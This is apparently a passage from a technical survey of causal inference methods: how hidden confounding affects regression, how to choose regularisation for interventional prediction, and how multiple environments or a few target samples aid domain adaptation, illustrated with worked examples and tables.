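**An informed person chooses the inputs.** Suppose yield depends on 1,000 soil properties with weights c, and V = 1. An experienced farmer can't name all the properties but can judge each field's overall quality well, and gives better fields more fertiliser. The dose is then x = Zc. If one unit of fertiliser adds one unit of yield, this matches the original farm example, and the predictor 2x has a causal gap of 2.

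A careless user of the theorem would set ℓ = 1,000, d_corr = 1 and b = 1. With β = 10, this would bound the gap by 0.28 with 99.9% confidence. The bound fails because the dose points exactly along c. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when the farmer is only partly informed. If a quarter of the variance of the dose follows soil quality and the rest is random, the gap is 0.5, which exceeds the bound of 0.14 obtained with the matching b of 0.5.

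Doctors who treat the patients they expect to benefit and shops that raise prices when they expect high demand also choose inputs with the outcome in mind. The assumption is more plausible when nobody sets the input with the outcome in mind, as with weather or a material's chemical composition, but people mostly want interventional predictions for inputs that somebody already controls.

With a single hidden cause (ℓ = 1), c can only be √V or −√V, so its direction can't be random in any useful sense. Janzing and Schölkopf describe a case in which one hidden cause z influences all the inputs, and the inputs' other variation is the same in every direction. Suppose there are nine inputs, each equal to z plus its own standard normal noise, and z adds cz to the outcome. The gap of the best observational predictor is then 1.8c², or 90% of the largest possible gap, even though linear functions have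 a correlation dimension of only 1.

Adding 999 unimportant hidden causes to the list does not help. This raises ℓ to 1,000, but nearly all of the squared length of c still lies along one axis, whereas a random direction gives each axis about a thousandth on average. The ℓ in the bound therefore counts the directions over which the confounding is evenly spread, not all the possible confounders listed.

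### Can the data supply the missing quantities?

Janzing notes that ℓ, b and d_corr are unobserved and expects the theorem to provide mostly "qualitative insights". An analyst can often bound d_corr by counting the model's parameters, but ℓ, b and V remain unknown. Another main criticism from the conference reviewer was that the paper has no sensitivity analysis to show how much confounding might remain.

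Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*, try to estimate the amount of confounding from the records. They assume that the causal slopes and the weights of the hidden causes both have random directions, and that the inputs are mixtures of at least as many hidden causes as there are inputs. Confounding then distorts the fitted slopes most in the directions in which the inputs vary least, so an analyst can look for it by checking how far the fitted slopes lean towards those directions.

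In simulations with 10 to 100 inputs and 10,000 samples, the estimates followed the true strength of confounding and improved slowly with more inputs. But overfitting tilts the slopes in the same way as confounding does. With 10 inputs and no confounding, the associated test detected confounding too often, even at 1,000 samples.

Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* that this method is generally biased when the number of inputs d grows in proportion to the sample size n. One of the quantities it uses is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n), which is 2 when there are half as many inputs as samples. They derive a corrected version that converges to the true confounding strength. Even if we assume independent mechanisms, the data determine only this overall strength, not the individual causal slopes. The method also can't estimate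 the strength if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

We can't use these estimates to test the assumption behind them. In the example with one hidden cause and nine inputs, suppose the inputs have no effect at all. The fitted slopes then come entirely from confounding, but they point in the direction in which the inputs vary most, so the formula that Rendsburg and colleagues analyse gives a confounding strength of exactly 0, even with unlimited data. On real data, Janzing and Schölkopf found that their method often seemed to underestimate confounding, and they suspect that real systems depart from the model.

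### Few hidden causes and many inputs

*Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025) assumes the opposite kind of confounding, called dense confounding, in which there are far fewer hidden causes than samples or inputs and each one affects many inputs. These hidden causes are detectable because they make many inputs vary together. Before fitting the trees, the method transforms the data to reduce variation in the directions where it is largest.

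Extending the earlier example from nine inputs to 250 shows why this can work. The single hidden cause still adds cz to the outcome, and each input is still z plus its own noise. The error in the fitted slopes now has a squared length of only 0.004c², spread evenly over the 250 inputs. Setting one input at random and leaving the others alone raises the risk by less than 0.0001c². Redrawing all 250 together from their usual joint distribution raises it by 1.99c², because the small errors all have the same sign and add up. The damage lies in a single direction, the one in which all the inputs rise together, and an analyst can find it from the inputs alone.

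*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) tests how much such a method depends on dense confounding. The simulations had 1,000 samples, 250 inputs and 20 hidden causes, and varied how many inputs the hidden causes affected. The method's advantage shrank gradually as that number fell, but the method remained competitive when they affected only a few.

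## How strongly should a model be regularised if it will be used under intervention?

Regularisation means penalising large coefficients when fitting a model. Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out data. If hidden confounding tends to make the coefficients too large, that penalty is too weak for a model that will guide interventions. In that case, the best penalty stays above zero even with unlimited data. Its size depends on the amount of confounding, which observational data alone do not determine.

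### Overfitting and confounding add the same kind of error

Write the outcome as Y = Xa + E, where a lists the causal slopes of the inputs X and E stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Least squares returns

a + e, with e = Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XE

Here Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Σ_XE lists the covariances between the inputs and E. In a finite sample, the entries of Σ_XE differ from zero by chance, even if the inputs and E are unrelated. This is overfitting, and e shrinks as the sample grows. If a hidden cause influences both the inputs and E, Σ_XE is also nonzero in the population, and e remains however large the sample is.

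In Janzing's model, the inputs are random mixtures of ℓ hidden causes, and E is another random mixture of the same causes. Janzing proves that, with unlimited data, e then has the same distribution as the error from fitting ℓ unconfounded records. Each hidden cause corresponds to one record. Its weights in the inputs correspond to that record's input values, and its weight in the outcome corresponds to that record's noise.

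For example, a linear model might have nine independent, normally distributed inputs and noise of variance 1. With 20 records and no confounding, the squared errors of the nine slopes add up to 0.9 on average. With unlimited records and 20 hidden causes that together add 1 to the outcome's variance, the average is also 0.9. Raising the 20 to 1,000 in either case lowers the average to 0.009.

The usual remedies for overfitting therefore also work against this kind of confounding. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared slopes. The lasso uses the sum of their absolute values instead, which sets some slopes to exactly zero. Statisticians normally reduce the penalty λ towards zero as the sample grows, but Janzing keeps it even with unlimited data. Suppose the causal slopes are normally distributed with variance τ², and the part of E that the inputs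 can predict has variance σ² in every direction. Then the most probable causal slopes, given the full observational distribution, are the ridge slopes with λ = σ²/τ². The same argument gives the lasso if the causal slopes follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero.

### The best penalty with unlimited data

In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, Vankadara and colleagues work out how large the penalty should be in a linear model with normally distributed variables. For a predictor with slopes s, the two risks are

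R_obs = Var(Xs − X(a + e)) + σ̃²
R_int = Var(Xs − Xa) + σ̃² + Var(Xe)

where σ̃² is the noise left over by the best observational predictor. The best slopes are a + e for observational risk and a for interventional risk. The excess interventional risk is the part that depends on s, Var(Xs − Xa).

They define the confounding strength as

ζ = e·(a + e) / B

where B is the sum of the squared observational slopes, |a + e|². It measures how much of the fitted signal comes from confounding. ζ is 0 without confounding and 1 if the inputs have no effect at all.

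Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The best penalty then follows in four steps.

1. Ridge regression minimises |s − (a + e)|² + λ|s|². The solution is s = k(a + e), with k = 1/(1 + λ), so the penalty multiplies every slope by the same factor.
2. The excess interventional risk is |k(a + e) − a|² = k²B − 2k a·(a + e) + |a|².
3. By the definition of ζ, a·(a + e) = (1 − ζ)B. The excess risk is therefore lowest at k = 1 − ζ, which means λ = ζ/(1 − ζ).
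4. If a and e are perpendicular, then |a|² = (1 − ζ)B. The excess risk is ζB without a penalty (k = 1), ζ(1 − ζ)B at the best penalty, and (1 − ζ)B if all slopes are zero (k = 0).

| Confounding strength ζ | Best penalty λ | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty | Excess risk, all slopes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20B | 0.16B | 0.80B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50B | 0.25B | 0.50B |
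| 0.8 | 4 | 0.80B | 0.16B | 0.20B |

At ζ = 0.5, the best penalty halves the excess risk. At ζ = 0.8, the best penalty removes 80%, but ignoring the inputs altogether would remove 75%. The best ridge predictor captures only a share 1 − ζ of the variation that the inputs cause, which is 20% at ζ = 0.8. Because the penalty shrinks all slopes by the same factor, an input that appears to matter only because of confounding still appears to matter just as much relative to the others.

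The result for λ doesn't require a and e to be perpendicular, so it also applies to the farms with a single input. On the original farm, the observational slope is 2 and the causal slope is 1, so ζ is 0.5. The best penalty is 1, which halves the slope to its causal value. On farm A, where only fertiliser raises the yield, ζ is 0 and the best penalty is 0. On farm B, where only soil does, ζ is 1 and the best penalty is infinite. The three farms have identical records, so no rule based on the records alone can choose the right penalty for each.

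Cross-validation chooses too weak a penalty because the held-out data have the same confounding as the training data. With unlimited data, it chooses no penalty. The best penalty for interventions raises the observational risk by ζ²B, which is 0.64B at ζ = 0.8, so it performs worse on held-out data. Janzing notes that the equivalent of cross-validation for confounding would need data from systems with different hidden mechanisms. Formulas that use the sample size to choose a model, such as AIC and BIC, would need to use the number of hidden causes instead.

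### The ConCorr algorithm

Janzing instead estimates the confounding strength and derives the penalty from it. The algorithm, ConCorr, works as follows.

1. Rescale the inputs to variance 1 if desired.
2. Compute the covariances among the inputs and between the inputs and the outcome.
3. Compute the least-squares slopes.
4. Estimate ζ from these slopes with Janzing and Schölkopf's method.
5. Multiply the squared length of the slopes by 1 − ζ to estimate the squared length of the causal slopes.
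6. Find the λ at which the ridge or lasso slopes have this length, and return those slopes.

The choice in step 1 can matter because rescaling uncorrelated inputs makes them vary equally in every direction, and that method then can't estimate ζ.

Step 6 doesn't minimise the interventional risk, even if the estimate of ζ is exact. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, matching the length of the causal slopes gives k = √(1 − ζ), whereas the best factor is 1 − ζ. The penalty is too weak here because the causal slopes are longer than the best guess at them. At ζ = 0.5 the excess risk is 0.29B, compared with 0.25B at the best penalty. At ζ = 0.8 it is 0.22B, which is worse than the 0.20B from setting all slopes to zero.

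Janzing tested ConCorr on simulated data with 30 inputs, measuring the error of the estimated slopes s against the true slopes a by |s − a|² / (|s − a|² + |a|²). This error is 0.5 when the estimated slopes are all zero. A run counts as a success if its error is at least 0.05 below both 0.5 and the error of plain least squares, and as a failure if it is at least 0.05 above either.

| Method | Successes, 50 records, no confounding | Failures | Successes, 1,000 records, confounding | Failures |
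|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCorr, ridge | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| ConCorr, lasso | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Cross-validation, ridge | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Cross-validation, lasso | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Cross-validation and ConCorr perform similarly when the errors come only from overfitting. With many records and confounding, cross-validation mostly fails and ConCorr mostly succeeds. But the simulated data match the assumptions of the method that estimates ζ, so this is the most favourable test for ConCorr. With few records and confounding, a case the theory doesn't cover, cross-validated lasso did about as well as ConCorr.

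The first real test used an optical device that Janzing and Schölkopf had built. A webcam image of 3 × 3 pixels appears on a laptop screen, and a light sensor in front of the screen measures its brightness. A random voltage controls two lamps, one shining on the webcam and one on the sensor, so it confounds the pixels with the measured brightness. The experimenters recorded the voltage, used it to compute the true slopes, and then hid it from the algorithm. In three of the 12 cases there was no error to correct. ConCorr clearly improved on cross-validation in three of the other nine and was never worse.

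The second test used 11 ingredients of red wines and the wines' taste scores. Alcohol has the largest slope and is correlated with other ingredients, so leaving it out creates confounding. With alcohol left out, least squares and cross-validation both had an error of about 0.8, which ConCorr reduced to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso. The squared error |s − a|² therefore fell from about 4|a|² to 0.82|a|² with ridge and 0.54|a|² with the lasso. Setting every slope to zero would give exactly |a|², so ridge was only slightly better than ignoring the ingredients. The test assumes that the data contain no other confounding and that alcohol doesn't itself cause changes in the other ingredients.

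### Limited data and double descent

With limited data, the slopes contain errors from both overfitting and confounding. Vankadara and colleagues derive the total when the number of inputs d and the number of records n are both large and their ratio γ = d/n is fixed. They start with the minimum-norm interpolator, which is ordinary least squares when γ is below 1. When γ is above 1, many sets of slopes fit the training data perfectly, and the interpolator is the shortest of them. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 and perpendicular a and e, its excess interventional risk is

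ζB + σ̃² γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1
ζB + (1 − 2ζ)(1 − 1/γ)B + σ̃²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

The table gives the results for B = 1 and σ̃² = 0.2.

| Inputs per record γ | Excess risk, ζ = 0.2 | Excess risk, ζ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 1.1 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| All slopes zero | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The error peaks when there are about as many inputs as records, because noise in the outcome then makes the fitted slopes very large. Beyond the peak it falls again, a pattern called double descent that also occurs in ordinary test error. With strong confounding, the interpolator does best when there are far more inputs than records, but only because its slopes are then close to zero, and even then it does no better than a model whose slopes are all zero.

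A ridge penalty removes the peak. The penalty that minimises the observational risk is λ = γσ̃²/B, which goes to zero as the number of records grows. Vankadara and colleagues prove that the best penalty for interventions is larger whenever ζ is positive, and that it increases with ζ. For two records per input (γ = 0.5) and the same B and σ̃², the best observational penalty is 0.1. Their formulas give these excess interventional risks:

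| ζ | Best penalty for interventions | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 | Best penalty for interventions applied | All slopes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Choosing the penalty by test error increases the excess risk only slightly at ζ = 0.2 but quadruples it at ζ = 0.8. Similarly, in a simulation with 30,000 records and 300 inputs, cross-validation was close to optimal at ζ = 0, but as ζ grew it did increasingly worse than choosing the penalty on an equally large set of interventional data.

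The best penalty also depends on the type of intervention. Vankadara and colleagues consider interventions that add a random change to each input instead of replacing its value. If the changes vary as much as the inputs, the risk under this intervention is the sum of the observational and interventional risks, apart from a constant. With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs, the best penalty is then ζ/(2 − ζ). At ζ = 0.8 this is 0.67, compared with 4 when the intervention replaces the inputs.

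### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Confounding can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a farmer gives more fertiliser to poorer soil, so that x := −z and y := 2x + z + ε. The records then follow y = x + ε, with a slope of 1 instead of the causal slope of 2. Here e and ζ are both −1. A positive penalty moves the slope further from 2, while the formula ζ/(1 − ζ) gives a penalty of −0.5, which raises the slope to 2. Similarly, a drug can look less effective than it is if doctors give higher doses to sicker patients.

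Vankadara and colleagues show that ζ = 0 is the dividing line. The best penalty for interventions is larger than the best observational penalty if ζ is positive, equal to it if ζ is 0, and smaller if ζ is negative. It is zero or negative exactly when

−ζB/σ̃² ≥ γ max(1, γ)/(1 − γ)²

With B/σ̃² = 5, this requires ζ to be at most −0.4 for two records per input, and at most −0.025 for ten. With fewer records, the model needs some penalty against overfitting, which offsets the effect of the negative confounding.

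They consider values of ζ between 0 and 1 the most relevant in practice, because independent causal mechanisms imply such values when there are many inputs. The farmer and doctor examples violate that assumption. Using a strong penalty can therefore do harm when people adjust an input to compensate for a problem.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) later derived the negative case without a causal model in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. They study "regression shift", in which the inputs keep their distribution but the outcome's dependence on them changes. Interventional risk is an example, with slopes a + e in training and a afterwards. For uncorrelated inputs, more records than inputs and very little noise, their condition for a negative best penalty reduces to ζ < 0. Their results also cover correlated inputs and outcomes that aren't linear in the inputs.

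Patil and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty for the new distribution, the risk never increases as the number of records per input grows, so there is no double descent. But finding that penalty requires knowledge of the new distribution, and they don't offer a way to choose it from training data.

### Inputs with unequal variances

The formula ζ/(1 − ζ) assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Suppose instead that the causal slopes and the hidden causes' weights are random, with variances σ_a² and σ_c², as in the model that Rendsburg and colleagues analyse. By Janzing's Bayesian argument, the best penalty with unlimited data is σ_c²/σ_a², whatever the covariance of the inputs. In terms of ζ, this is

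λ = ζ / ((1 − ζ)τ)

where τ is the average of 1/variance over the inputs' principal directions. If half of these directions have variance 1.9 and half have 0.1, τ is 5.3. At ζ = 0.84, the best penalty is then 1, whereas the formula for equal variances gives 5.3.

The equal-variance formula also applies only when neither Janzing and Schölkopf's estimator nor the corrected version can determine ζ, so an analyst would have to assume its value or get it from other data.

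Ridge regression can also shrink the wrong slopes. It multiplies the slope in a direction with variance v by v/(v + λ), so it shrinks slopes most in the directions where the inputs vary least. In Janzing's model, confounding also distorts the slopes most in those directions. But when a few hidden causes each affect many inputs, confounding distorts the slopes most in the directions where the inputs vary most, and ridge shrinks those slopes least.

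In the earlier example with one hidden cause and nine inputs, all the confounding lies in the direction in which the inputs rise together. That direction has variance 10, and the others have variance 1. A penalty of 1 shrinks the slope in the confounded direction by only 9% but halves the slopes in the others. If the causal effects lie mainly in those other directions, the penalty removes a much larger share of them than of the confounding.

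### Nonlinear models

Vankadara and colleagues outline an extension to kernel methods, which fit nonlinear functions, but leave the derivation to future work. Research on nonlinear models has instead mostly assumed this second kind of confounding, with few hidden causes and many affected inputs. *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) provides theory for outcomes that are sums of nonlinear functions, each of a single input. The theorem in *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* shows that, after the method transforms the data, the confounding left in the training objective shrinks in proportion to the larger of 1/√n and 1/√d, where n is the number of records and d the number of inputs. Adding records is therefore not enough unless the number of inputs also grows.

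*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* tests the role of regularisation. Gradient boosting adds many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors, and stopping early regularises the model. In simulations with hidden confounding, ordinary boosting ran for too many iterations when cross-validation set the stopping point, so the model fitted the confounding. This agrees with the linear theory, although the confounding differs in kind.

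The modified method gives each direction in the data a weight w, which is small where the inputs vary most. In the linear version that the theory covers, the share of the signal learned in a direction after m steps is 1 − (1 − νw)^m, where ν is the learning rate. With ν = 0.05 and 100 steps, the model learns 99% of the signal in a direction with w = 1, but only 5% in one with w = 0.01. After 10,000 steps, it has learned 99% in both. The weights therefore only delay the model from learning the confounded signal, so the method depends on stopping training in time. It also requires that little of the true effect lies in directions with small w.

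The method chooses when to stop boosting by a modified form of cross-validation. It adds a second component to the predictions for held-out records that absorbs variation along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Fitting the confounding with the trees then lowers the validation error by less. In simulations, the chosen number of steps was close to the number that minimised the error against the true causal function. But when the hidden cause affected the outcome only through its square, the standard version of the method did little better than ordinary boosting. A kernel version, which allows for nonlinear confounding, did better.

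The same paper tests the method on house prices in 506 districts of Boston, with location as the hidden confounder. The mean squared difference from the predictions of a reference model, which was given each district's coordinates, was 5.26 for the deconfounded model and 45.40 for ordinary boosting. Ordinary boosting also predicted that prices first rise with nitrogen oxide pollution and then fall, whereas the other two models predicted a steady decline. The reference model is itself an estimate from observational data, so the test measures how well the method replaces a missing confounder, not how well it predicts the result of an intervention.

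Ordinary cross-validation becomes useful again when there are data from two different environments. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) uses two such environments for nonlinear systems with hidden confounding. Its penalty moves the predictor away from the one with the lowest average risk and towards one determined by the differences between the environments, and cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty.

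## How much do several environments or a few interventional samples help?

Data from several environments (settings such as different hospitals, years or experimental conditions) help a learner find predictors that stay accurate when conditions change, but only for changes like those in the data. A few labelled samples from the setting where people will use the model, or from an experiment that changes the inputs, can help more than thousands of extra observational records, because they reveal errors that those records can't.

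### Why a target's direct causes predict stably

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The noise terms U are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

X₁ := U₁, X₂ := U₂
Y := X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
X₃ := Y + U₃, X₄ := Y + U₄

Suppose a developer trains a model in one clinic for use in another, where something raises X₁, X₂ and X₃ by t each. The predictor X₁ + X₂ has error U_Y in both clinics because the changes do not alter the assignment for Y, so its risk is 1 for any t. The best predictor in the first clinic is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, with a risk of 1/3. In the second clinic, X₃ rises by t more than the change in Y explains, which adds t/3 to this predictor's error and t²/9 to its risk.

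The table gives the risk in the second clinic for linear models that learned from plentiful data in the first.

| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| X₁, X₂ (both causes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |

A predictor that uses only one of the two causes isn't stable, because the other cause also shifts. Adding the symptom X₄ to both causes halves the risk without losing stability, since the mechanism of X₄ is the same in both clinics. For shifts below about 1.2, the unstable model with all four inputs performs best. The predictor that uses both causes is stable only if Y's own mechanism doesn't change and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

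### Searching for stable predictors

Invariant causal prediction looks for the direct causes by comparing environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, collect every model whose accuracy is the same in all the environments.

1. For each subset of the inputs, test whether a single linear relationship with the outcome, with the same distribution of errors, fits every environment.
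2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the inputs that all these subsets have in common.

If the assumptions hold and each test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, the full set of causes passes with probability at least 95%. When it does, every input the procedure returns is a cause.

The procedure may return too few causes to be useful. If the developer's two source clinics differ only in X₁, all eight subsets that include X₁ pass, and the procedure returns only X₁, the one input they share. X₁ is a cause, but the model based on it alone has the largest risk in the table. Kostin and colleagues note that the procedure often returns no inputs, for instance when the environments are too similar or a hidden confounder affects the outcome.

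Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky et al., 2019) applies the idea to learned representations by looking for a representation of the input for which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment. However, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the method often does no better than ordinary training, and that a predictor using only unstable features can achieve a lower training error than the best stable one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical version can miss simple invariances even with unlimited data, and is very sensitive to sampling noise. More environments don't always help. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) describes a case with one stable and one unstable yes-or-no feature. If the stable feature disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time, the practical version with squared loss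 can fail even with infinitely many additional environments.

Which invariance to enforce also depends on the causal structure. Behnam and Wang (2026) point out in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that if the label causes the features, the representation should be independent of the environment among cases with the same label. If the features cause the label, enforcing that condition can remove the causal signal. Their method chooses among three conditions by measuring how much the data violate each, which requires environments that differ enough to distinguish the conditions.

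### Protection against shifts of limited size

Models that use only the causes are unnecessarily cautious when the changes are small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise for linear systems. An anchor A is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the laboratory that processed a sample. Let r = Y − Xb be the mistake of a predictor with slopes b, and let P_A r be the part of r that a linear function of the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

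E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises mistakes that vary with the anchor.

Let M list how strongly the anchor moves each input, the outcome and each hidden variable. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the largest risk over all shifts v with

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

A shift v adds its entries to the variables' assignments, and A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue. With a single anchor of variance 1, the set contains cM for every number c between −√γ and √γ, where M is the shift that one unit of the anchor produces.

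In their example, the anchor is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent standard normal variables:

X := A + H + ε_X
Y := X + 2H + ε_Y

If a shift of size t replaces A, a predictor with slope b has risk (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1. The slope b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ) minimises the worst-case risk over t² ≤ γ. The last column of the table gives the interventional risk when X is assigned at random with its usual variance of 3.

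| γ | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1 (as in training) | Shift of √5 | Shift of 5 | Lottery sets X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 | 5.24 |
| ∞ (causal effect) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The slope for γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case risk for shifts of up to √5, but the causal slope does better beyond a shift of about 3.5.

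The lottery is outside the set of shifts at every γ because it cuts the link between X and H, which a shift leaves in place. Under the lottery, the slope for γ = 5 has a risk of 5.24, above its guaranteed maximum of 4.43. The guarantee also fails if H shifts, because the anchor never moved H in training. A shift of √5 in H adds 20 to the risk of the causal slope, 14.7 to that of the slope for γ = 5 and 8.9 to that of least squares, so the causal slope is the worst of the three. If the anchor does move the hidden variable in training, the guarantee covers such shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example of this in which the causal slope does worse than least squares at every size of shift.

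Kania and Wit (2022), in a paper with the same main title as Janzing's *Causal Regularization*, trade off risk on the training data against guarantees for new data. A stronger penalty makes a model's risk more stable but raises its risk on the training data. They prove finite-sample bounds for every strength of the penalty and show that cross-validation is adequate for attaining them. Their method requires a linear system and one environment without interventions.

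The two-environment method in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* extends theirs without either requirement and assumes only that the variables have finite variance. A linear predictor's risk depends only on the average squares and products of the variables, so a limit on how far these averages move is also a limit on the risk. For environments within that limit,

worst-case risk = ½(R₁ + R₂) + (γ/2) R_Δ

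R₁ and R₂ are the risks in the two environments. R_Δ measures how far the slopes are from those at which the difference R₁ − R₂ is stationary, with more weight on directions in which the inputs differ more between environments. The equation covers only differences like those between the two environments, scaled up by γ, so it gives no extra protection against changes in an input that behaves the same way in both.

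The stable slopes also need not be causal. In one simulation, the second environment shifted two inputs and the outcome. The true causal slopes were 1 and 0, but the method moved towards 0.44 and −0.92, relying mostly on an input that was an effect of the outcome. For the slopes to be causal, the average outcome given its direct causes and the average product of each input and the causal model's error must both be the same in the two environments.

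### A few labelled samples from the target

All these methods protect against a range of possible targets, but a developer who can label a few cases from the target setting can choose the model that works best there. Kostin and colleagues study how many labels this takes. The learner has many samples from a source distribution P, n_Q labelled samples from the target Q and a list ℐ of candidate feature sets. For each feature set, it fits a linear model to the source data.

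The list depends on what the learner knows about the causes. If there are no hidden confounders, and the learner knows the causal graph and which mechanisms differ in the target, the list needs only one set. With partial knowledge, it contains the sets that might be stable, such as the eight sets that passed the test with two clinics. With no knowledge, it contains every subset of the inputs.

A candidate's excess risk is its risk on the target minus the risk of the best linear model for the target. Its margin Δ is its excess risk minus the best candidate's excess risk.

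1. Split the target samples into two halves, and fit a new linear model to the first half.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from the new model's. If none remain, return the new model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that does nearly as well as the best of them.
4. Discard candidates whose predictions are further from the average than a threshold of order log|ℐ|/n_Q, and repeat from step 3 until no more drop out.
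5. Return the last average. If the final round would discard every candidate, return the one closest to the average.

With probability at least 1 − α, the result has an excess risk of at most the smaller of

C (d + ln(1/α)) / n_Q and ε* + Δ_max + 3r(n_P)

where d is the number of inputs, ε* is the best candidate's excess risk, Δ_max is the largest margin too small for the learner to detect, and r(n_P) is the error from limited source data. The first quantity is the usual rate for a model that learns only from the target. The learner therefore does no worse than that rate even if every candidate is poor, for example because the outcome's own mechanism has changed. The theorem needs bounded variables and at least on the order of d ln d target samples.

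If the source data are plentiful and ε* is small, margins of order log|ℐ|/n_Q are enough for the learner to match the best candidate. The usual alternative, comparing the candidates' average errors on the target samples as cross-validation does, generally requires margins of order √(log|ℐ|/n_Q). If two candidates' predictions differ by D (root mean square) and the outcome's noise has standard deviation σ, the difference between their squared errors on a single case has a standard deviation of about 2σD. Averaging over n_Q cases therefore leaves a chance error of about 2σD/√n_Q. Two candidates can have a large D and still have almost the same risk, so this chance error can exceed a margin that is much larger than 1/n_Q. The largest chance error grows like √(log|ℐ|) as the number of candidates increases.

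Averaging avoids this problem. If two candidates have equal risk, the average of their predictions has a risk lower by D²/4. Candidates that are further apart are harder to choose between, but averaging them also reduces risk more.

Leaving out constants and taking the noise variance as 1, the required margins are as follows.

| Candidates | Target samples | Order of margin, Kostin and colleagues | Order of margin, direct comparison |
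|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.012 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.186 |

For 10 candidates, the learner reaches 0.012 with 200 samples, while a direct comparison would need about 17,400. The constants matter in practice. For example, allowing for a 5% chance of failure adds ln 20 to the numerator, which raises 0.012 to 0.026.

The slow rate is a worst case, however. If the best candidate is also the best linear model for the target, D² equals the margin Δ, so the chance error is 2σ√(Δ/n_Q), which is smaller than Δ once Δ exceeds 4σ²/n_Q. A direct comparison therefore also works at margins of order log|ℐ|/n_Q when ε* is small, the case in which Kostin and colleagues guarantee the best candidate's risk.

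No method can do much better with two candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that if n_Q is below a constant times 1/Δ, then for every learner there is some problem on which its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with a fixed positive probability, even with unlimited source data. Much as in the argument about farms A and B, two targets that favour different candidates produce nearly indistinguishable samples, although here more target samples eventually separate them. The proof covers only lists of two, and whether longer lists require the factor log|ℐ| is still open.

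When two models are hard to tell apart, choosing the wrong one often adds little error. In the skin cancer example with t = 1.2, the model with all four inputs and the stable model with three differ in error by only 0.007, and detecting that difference takes more than 100 samples. At t = 5 the difference is 2.6, and a handful of samples is enough to detect it. In simulations with only four target samples, the learner did worse than the stable model at medium shifts, especially with longer lists. With eight samples, its performance was much closer to the stable model's.

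Kostin and colleagues also ran three tests on real data.

- **Light tunnel.** This physical device has a light source, polarisers and sensors, and its causal structure is known. The learner had 10,000 samples from each of three source environments, and the target was a new intervention that caused a strong shift. The model that learned only from the source data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new method had a low error with few target samples, and it beat direct comparison when there were more.
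- **Gene expression.** The task was to predict one gene's activity from nine others, in cells where the experimenters had suppressed a gene. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature sets, so the list contained all 512 subsets. There were at most 60 labelled target samples, for which log|ℐ|/n_Q is about 0.10.
- **Camera images.** The candidates were 21 linear models on top of a pretrained image network. Ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation gave very similar models with large errors on the target. Direct comparison did worse than learning from the target samples alone, while the new method matched the better of the best candidate and the target-only model.

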